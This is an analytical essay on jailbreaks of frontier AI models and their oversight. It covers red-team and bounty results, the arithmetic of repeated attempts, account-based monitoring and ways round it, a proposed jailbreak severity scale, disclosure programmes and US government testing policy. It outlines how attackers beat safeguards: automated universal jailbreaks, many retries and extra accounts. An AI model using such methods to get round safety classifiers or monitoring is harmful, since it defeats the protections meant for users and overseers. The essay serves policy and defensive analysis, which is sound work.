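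These results are good, but there are three reasons for caution. First, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in its field, and the technique that answered at least six of eight seems to meet that definition. They claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak only by requiring answers to all eight. Second, the numbers of successes are very small. Red-teamers found 13 such techniques in 695,000 attempts on the older kind of system, so at the same rate one would expect between three and four in 198,000 attempts. Finding one instead is encouraging, but some of the improvement could be luck. Third, the researchers mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the version just before this one, although the bounty hunters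 had found none.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of very difficult science questions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. This helps defenders, though the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a determined attacker could find one that reduces the model's performance less.

### The tests of Fable 5

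Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model's cyber safeguards. The company's automated attacker, which could start over whenever the safeguards blocked it, completed 5% of the short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. In a public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none worked.

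UK AISI did better with new techniques. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short testing period and that the time taken was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength. It was still improving the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

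Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. AISI's result may contradict this, depending on the definition of "universal". A technique that gets answers to a range of separate questions could be universal under NIST's definition, even if it fails on the long tasks that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

The contrast between the 30 public jailbreaks and AISI's few hours of work shows why it matters who does the testing. A defence against known techniques may do little against someone who invents a new one, and that process is becoming automated. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply it to Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's. The firm found no universal jailbreak but got answers to some individual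 questions.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its classifiers are perfect, but it expects them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and promises to update them quickly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. All these figures describe the model of June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, released in September, reports additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

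### Why testing cannot show that a model is secure

Users can type anything, so testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible requests. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word requests. Most of these are gibberish, but many jailbreaks rely on unusual wording, so a developer cannot assume that strange requests are harmless.

Test results can be used to estimate how often untried requests would succeed, but only if those requests resemble the ones tested. In the private bounty for Fable 5, red-teamers made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. By a standard rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or one in every 670 attempts. This estimate does not apply to future attackers who are more skilled than the people in the bounty or have tools that the bounty did not allow.

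An attacker and a defender may also send exactly the same request, which is a problem better testing would not solve. Suppose a hospital uses a common open-source program to book appointments. Its security engineer pastes the code into Fable 5 and asks for any serious flaws. A thief who wants to break into the hospital's systems downloads the same code and asks the same question in the same words. The classifier receives identical text in both cases, so it cannot block the thief without also blocking the engineer. More training cannot fix this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

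A developer can get around this only by learning more about its users. Anthropic therefore directs people who do riskier security work to Opus 4.8, through a programme that verifies them. Verification can also fail, because people steal accounts and some engineers are criminals themselves.

The claim that complete prevention is impossible applies to useful models, since a model that refused every request would be perfectly secure but useless. The claim rests on these two arguments and on AISI's record of breaking every system it tested, which together are not a mathematical proof that every model can be jailbroken. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to the flaws that ordinary software always has, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and repair.

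### What a hundred attempts can do

A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks can still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts instead, the attacker's chance falls to about 10% over 100 attempts, but it is 63% again over 1,000.

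Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, which can help either the developer or the attacker. Someone who sends the same request 100 times will probably get the same result nearly every time, so the 100 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Once an attacker has found a technique that works reliably, they can reuse it and share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

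A safeguard's average block rate can hide a technique that always works. If the safeguard always stops 99 out of 100 techniques and never stops the other one, it blocks 99% of attempts by someone who picks techniques at random, but none by someone who knows which technique works and uses it.

Monitoring helps the defender by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has just under a 10% chance overall. Limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 helps about as much as making the classifier ten times better. But the attacker can open more accounts, and with ten accounts the chance rises to 63%. Monitoring therefore works best when accounts are hard to get, for instance because they require proof of identity or a payment card that the user has not used before.

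Monitoring also takes time, and closing an account does not take back an answer the attacker already has. Monitoring is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs the model's help for days than against one who needs a single piece of information.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A developer could make every attack less likely to succeed by widening the safety margin, but this would block more honest users. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block 100,000 out of 10 million. At the 2025 system's refusal rate of 0.38%, the number would be at most 38,000, and at the 2026 system's rate of 0.05%, it would be at most 5,000. The true numbers may be lower because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous.

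Because attacks are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless even when the classifier is quite accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous requests among the 10 million harmless ones, and the classifier catches 990 of the dangerous ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also blocks 100,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is dangerous. This makes simple rules for closing accounts risky. A programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests would have about ten blocked, and would lose the account under a rule that closes accounts after ten blocked attempts. Human review of stored traffic can help distinguish these users from attackers, but it costs money and reduces their privacy.

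False positives affect some users more than others. Someone using Fable 5 to plan a holiday will rarely trigger the cyber classifiers, but a security engineer may trigger them all day. If the engineer gives up and leaves a flaw unrepaired, the safeguard has made their employer less safe. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces this harm because users still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

A developer can also narrow a margin that turns out to be wider than necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company changed the biology classifier after launch so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests. In June, it widened the margin for the cyber classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the new classifier does not block fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough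 to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts are of little use to an attacker, and the calculation about 100 attempts matters much less.

### What it is fair to ask of a developer

If the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort, as AISI found, then a developer has little excuse when a well-known jailbreak works on its advanced model in ten minutes. It is fair to expect such a developer to stop known techniques, make new ones take skilled people days of work, watch for persistent attackers, respond quickly to reports of successful jailbreaks, and give outside testers enough time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing AISI's unflattering interim findings, but it released Fable 5 while AISI was still working on an attack that might have succeeded at longer tasks. Waiting another week or two would have cost Anthropic some sales, but everyone would have learned more about the risk.

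A model that takes several days to jailbreak will deter most thieves, who can find easier ways to make money. But a foreign intelligence service can assign ten experts to the problem for a month and keep what they find secret, so the developer may never learn that there is a flaw to fix.

Some models are too dangerous to release if the developer cannot secure them. If a single successful jailbreak could help somebody kill thousands of people, safeguards that last a few days are not good enough, and a promise to repair them afterwards does little to help. The developer should keep such a model to itself or offer it only to people it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

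As a rule for all models, however, it would forbid every system AISI has tested, including many that would give a criminal little beyond what a search engine or an older model already provides. Also, while a model is kept off the market, other developers, some of them less careful, will probably soon reach the same ability, because, as AISI points out, the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay criminals' cheap access to that ability, and AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". A hospital can use that time to find and repair its security flaws, and can do so faster with access to a good model.

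Any company can argue that somebody else would have released the model anyway, which makes the argument convenient for developers. It is convincing only when a jailbroken model would add little to what attackers can already do, or when defenders would gain a lot from having the model early. The developer usually has the best evidence on both points, but it also profits from the release, so its claims alone should not decide whether the argument holds.

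## The terms of Fable 5's return and the proposed severity scale

The technical talks of 15 June ended without agreement, but by 18 June the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to judge jailbreaks in general, Politico reported in *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, and Tom Brown, one of its founders, led the talks for the company. The two sides wanted common benchmarks for how far a future jailbreak bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed, and what practical consequences it had. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*, they also wanted to settle when the government should intervene.

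### What Anthropic did and promised

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. Anthropic describes them as a set of US organisations, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as government organisations. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. Anthropic protects it mainly by choosing who may use it, so a jailbreak that any Fable 5 customer could try mattered less for Mythos 5. In a letter that day, Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after.

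In between, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It gives no figure for variations on that technique. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old ones too, the government's own testers did not see the Amazon finding as a sign of generally weak safeguards. The government lifted the order after Anthropic addressed one technique, and never required it to show that Fable 5 could resist jailbreaks in general.

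The fix caused more false positives for honest programmers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. Before it releases a model that advances the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test them. When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing. It will also work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

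These promises would help with the shortage of government staff that officials complained about in June, but they would also make the government partly dependent on Anthropic's computers and engineers when it tests Anthropic's models. The company named no amounts or deadlines, and it acknowledges that some of the commitments reflect work it was already doing. It also did not define a "significant" jailbreak, so for now Anthropic decides which ones the government hears about.

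The settlement gave other developers little to plan with, because they knew that fixing one technique had been enough once but not whether it would be enough again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* expresses doubt that the government should intervene in releases at all, but argues that if it does, companies need to know in advance what standard they must meet. Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

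### How the severity scale works

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster |
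| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

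Capability gain, the first axis, concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to get working, but then produces attacks that only a few human hackers could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If the model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, capability gain is lower because the attacker needs the expertise to tell which two.

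The four scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old database attack that many tutorials explain, is CJS-0.

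Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is CJS-0 no matter how easy or well known it is. The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report. Somebody who suspected that the same technique could get much more out of Fable 5 would score it higher. In June, the two sides could have used the scale to identify what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed tests to settle it.

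People may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

### Log4Shell and the comparison with software flaws

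Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. Anthropic imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. In December 2021, the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would provide no capability gain and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

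The Log4Shell dates show how fast a CJS level can change. JFrog's *Log4Shell 0 day vulnerability all you need to know* explains that Alibaba's security staff reported the flaw to Apache, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, and that a working exploit appeared on Twitter on 9 December. On 1 December, a jailbroken model that found Log4Shell would have given a thief something that almost nobody else had. By 10 December, the thief could have copied the exploit from Twitter, so the jailbreak would have added little. But a hospital that used Log4j was in more danger by then, because many more attackers knew about the flaw. A CJS level measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, so the hospital's total danger has to be measured separately.

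The example also shows why reviewers need to use judgement as well as add up the scores. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if the flaw is as bad as Log4Shell, so the total could understate how serious the 1 December jailbreak was. A sensible reviewer would raise the level, since Log4Shell was then an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a type of security problem will never be completely solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so that they can decide what to deal with first. CVSS scores usually quoted are base scores, which describe the flaw itself, such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage they can do. Optional adjustments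 cover things that change, such as whether exploits are circulating. Log4Shell has a base score of 10, which stays the same however many scanners detect the flaw. A jailbreak's CJS level, however, falls as other tools catch up and rises if somebody publishes the technique, so it is not very informative without a date.

### Objections to the scale

One worry is that the companies drafting the scale will have their own models rated on it. Anthropic gave the most weight to capability gain, which was also the basis of its main argument against the June order. The benchmarks Politico described included how far somebody had bypassed the safeguards, which is closer to what had reportedly alarmed the NSA. Breadth partly covers this, but none of the four axes measures it directly. I don't think this makes the choice of axes wrong, because what an attacker gains is a large part of what matters.

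Who assigns the scores matters more than who chose the axes. The rule against lowering a level gives little protection if the developer sets the provisional level, because it can start with low scores if it wants a low result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers like to boast about how well their models withstand attacks, which gives them a reason to understate successful ones. They support the CJS scale but want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to sign off on overriding the expert, and published statistics would include the override.

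A second problem is that capability gain depends on how well other companies protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test of the same attacks on four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally good at finding flaws, and somebody jailbreaks both. Read literally, the scale could put both jailbreaks at CJS-0, because an attacker who lost access to either model could use the other. Each company could then cite its competitor's failure as a reason not to hurry its own fix. If one of them fixed its model, the severity rating of the other's jailbreak would rise.

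This is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm one jailbreak adds, but a bad way to decide whether a developer must fix it. That decision would be better based on what the jailbreak would give an attacker if comparable models were properly protected. The baseline would still include freely available tools and models that nobody can withdraw.

Discoverability has a similar weakness. A technique that a trusted finder keeps secret scores zero on this axis, which makes sense when the worry is that ordinary criminals will get hold of it. But a foreign intelligence service might already have found the same technique and kept it secret.

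Even a correct severity score does not determine who must act. Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe. Its example is one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic sets no deadlines for less extreme cases. Nor does it propose a severity level at which the government could order a model's withdrawal, although the June talks were reportedly meant to settle when the government should intervene.

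Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a software security method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this better. It gives software suppliers and the organisations that use their software separate sets of questions, each leading to a decision such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. A version for jailbreaks could specify what Anthropic, a cloud host such as AWS, and a firm with Fable 5 in its product should each do about a jailbreak rated CJS-3.

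### Who has adopted it

As of December 2026, no company or government is known to have formally adopted the CJS scale. The closest thing to adoption is a similar scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

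The Forum also uses four ratings, each from zero to three, and combines them into a final rating from low to critical. It treats capability gain as the most important rating and uses it to limit how far the others can move the result. A jailbreak gets a three for capability gain if it lets the model carry out attacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. It gets a three for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned. The Forum stresses that a zero means a company's ordinary policies and security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless. This clarification is useful because a company could otherwise treat a zero as permission to do nothing.

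0DIN, which pays people who find jailbreaks, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using different criteria, explained in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Forty per cent of the score depends on how many companies and models the technique affects, and the rest on how flexible the technique is and how dangerous the outputs are. A technique that works on every company's model would score well on 0DIN's scale, but it could be CJS-0 if the answers added nothing to what attackers already had.

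### Who should hear about a jailbreak

Amazon's researchers could easily get attention for their finding because their company had invested billions in Anthropic and their chief executive could call the treasury secretary. A graduate student who finds a worse jailbreak has neither advantage, and may be breaking the developer's terms of use just by looking for one.

The student can now report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The finder may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

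The rules are much stricter for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for these, but finders must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is fixed. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak works, since publishing it could help somebody build a weapon. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these agreements also keep findings from governments and other developers indefinitely. Officials may learn about a dangerous jailbreak only if the developer chooses to report it, so Anthropic's promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks matters more.

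Other companies offer outsiders less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

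Outside researchers had proposed a remedy before the Fable 5 dispute. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who test them in good faith, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company affected. Under a similar plan from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the student would send the jailbreak to an independent clearinghouse, which would grade it and notify the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix, and then the student could publish it and receive a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they know the problem well but may also benefit if outside testing expands.

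The clearinghouse would have to guard its collection of working jailbreaks, because criminals and intelligence services would want to steal it. Deadlines would be harder to set than for ordinary software, since a fix for a jailbreak may be partial and may block honest users, as the one for Fable 5 did. But telling developers and the government together seems better than leaving the choice to the finder or to one company. It would also give officials an independent severity grade at the start, which they lacked when they heard about Amazon's finding.

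Some channels for sharing reports of flaws already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though outsiders cannot see how much they share. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has passed reports of software flaws between the people who find them and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

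## What the US government has taken on since June 2026

Before 2026, the US government mostly dealt with jailbreaks by encouraging companies to look for them. In August 2023 the White House supported a public contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to get several companies' chatbots to break their own rules. That summer it also got developers to promise voluntarily, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to share information about attempts to get around safeguards. Seven companies signed up in July. IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and five others joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which called the promises a "bridge to government action".

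In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates a more cautious approach to June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on AI security and, four days later, a national security memorandum.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order is mostly about measuring how well models can attack computer systems and preparing those systems to withstand attacks. It doesn't contain the words "jailbreak" or "safeguard".

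Several agencies, including the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches that threshold after consulting other officials.

If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation, and attackers could use them as a list of what officials fear most. But because the tests are secret, a developer cannot check whether the NSA held a competitor to the same threshold.

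The tests measure what a model can do, but the danger of a jailbreak also depends on who can get the model to do it. For example, the NSA could reasonably give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same score because they share an underlying model, even though far more people could try to jailbreak Fable 5. The order does not require anyone to test whether safeguards hold, so officials who want to know would have to find out during the early access the order also provides for.

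Under that arrangement, a developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), relaying earlier reports, instead describes the period as 30 days before public release, which could be much later. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to some banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could start work at the beginning of September, and the banks and hospitals would have another month to look for jailbreaks before the public release. If the 30 days ran up to the public release, the government would start after the banks and hospitals.

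The government and the developer would also choose the trusted partners together. This might avoid another dispute like the one over the organisations that Anthropic reportedly added to the government's list for Mythos.

The order also covers defence. The Treasury had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that wanted to join. Its staff are supposed to coordinate searches to avoid duplicate work, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and distribute the fixes. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

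This could limit the damage from every jailbreak, including those that nobody reports. But a rural hospital may have two people looking after all its computers, and a list of 40 urgent repairs won't help much if they have no time to make them. The order provides no new money for such staff. It also gives the clearinghouse no role in handling jailbreaks, so the graduate student from the last section would still have to report a jailbreak to the developer.

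Finally, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and doesn't make jailbreaking a crime. Someone who jailbreaks an AI code checker and uses it to break into a hospital's computers could go to prison for the break-in, just as he could if he hadn't used AI. It is sensible not to criminalize jailbreaking itself, because many of the people who jailbreak models are researchers trying to make them safer.

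On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to act against foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will also write guidance on prosecutions. Prosecution may deter thieves in the United States, but foreign intelligence officers can usually ignore an American indictment.

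### The clause against licensing

The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

The order's promise and Lutnick's letter conflict less in law than they appear to. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and Lutnick relied on export-control law instead. Under another provision, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Even if the letter had plainly broken the promise, Anthropic could not have sued for that and would have had to show that the letter broke some other law.

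This offers little reassurance to a company planning a release. Such a company had good reason to think that the government had chosen a voluntary system. It also had some time to plan for one, because Politico had published a nearly identical draft on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. She also points readers to Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the order, "AI Governance by Phone Call", a title that turned out to fit the events of 12 June.

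The June controls also put pressure on other developers to cooperate voluntarily. Developers may refuse when officials ask for early access to a model, but they will probably agree because they have seen the same officials impose controls under a different law.

### The August testing framework

On 4 August, officials presented the testing framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The available descriptions come from unnamed people who know about the briefing, and one told her that only a handful of companies were in the room.

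By these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the parameters private), state of the art, and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it.

Officials asked for models as close as possible to the version the company will launch. This should make the reviews more useful for finding jailbreaks, because a developer may adjust its classifiers until shortly before release, and an attack on an early version may not work on the final one. But it also means reviewers find problems late. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak two weeks before a launch it has already promised to customers will be tempted to go ahead.

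During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Nolan quotes an Axios report that the company's own employees would also have limited access. This restriction may be meant to stop companies from using a powerful model internally before anyone outside has checked it, a risk that many earlier proposals for regulation did not address. But it could delay repairs, because if reviewers find a jailbreak, the developer's engineers will need the model to train and test a better classifier.

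The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry officials most. Nolan found disagreement about which companies this helps. Developers trying to catch up would face fewer hurdles, but some makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that seem to have the government's approval.

The administration has also not published the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Nor has the administration said what happens after a bad result, which is the omission that matters most for jailbreaks. If reviewers find a universal jailbreak on day 20, presumably the developer could release the model anyway, since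 the framework is voluntary, and the government could respond with another export-control letter. Other developers cannot plan for either outcome, and a hospital that wants to build the model into its systems does not know whether it will still be available in a month.

OpenAI's experience suggests that officials already expected more than voluntary cooperation. SiliconANGLE reported on 3 August, the day before the meeting, that the White House had recently told OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. In a staggered release, a few customers get the model first, which leaves time to find and fix jailbreaks before everyone can try them. Staggering a release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, as happened in June, because few customers depend on the new model yet. Asking a developer to do this is reasonable, but the executive order gave officials no power to require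 it, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused.

### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación in November. If each tester costs $250,000 a year in pay, equipment and office space, $10 million pays for 40 testers and no computing time. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which would also make it less dependent on the computing power Anthropic has promised.

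The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, has also run the centre since then. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing, without changing what the term covers for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

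More seriously, the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. In August, members of Congress started asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. A report on jailbreaks would have to leave out the techniques that worked, but it could still give the results. UK AISI did this when it published how many minutes or hours its testers needed to break two systems. When CAISI tested Fable 5, the public learned its opinion of Anthropic's safeguards from Anthropic itself.

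Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. More influence would help, because good test results are of little use if the officials making decisions never see them.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. It has a reason to prefer good news about developers' safeguards if it wants to show that its agreement with them is working. The June dispute suggests that it might also be tempted to make a developer's safeguards look worse when it is angry with that developer. Publishing the results would protect against both kinds of distortion, since outside experts could compare them with their own findings.

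### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) concludes that the White House had apparently reversed course since its June order, which set up government scrutiny of models before release.

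Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members that oversees the work and receives the auditor's reports.

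These are good practices, and the outside audit is the most valuable of them because developers now do most of their own testing. But the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose one developer sets its classifier to block nearly all requests to find flaws in software, and another blocks only requests that mention an attack. Both classifiers could work as intended and pass the audit, though the second would be much easier to get around.

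The Accord lacks the common standard that would solve this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement specifies no single testing method and no government-appointed auditor. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The Associated Press adds that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Evaluators may therefore soften critical reports to avoid losing clients.

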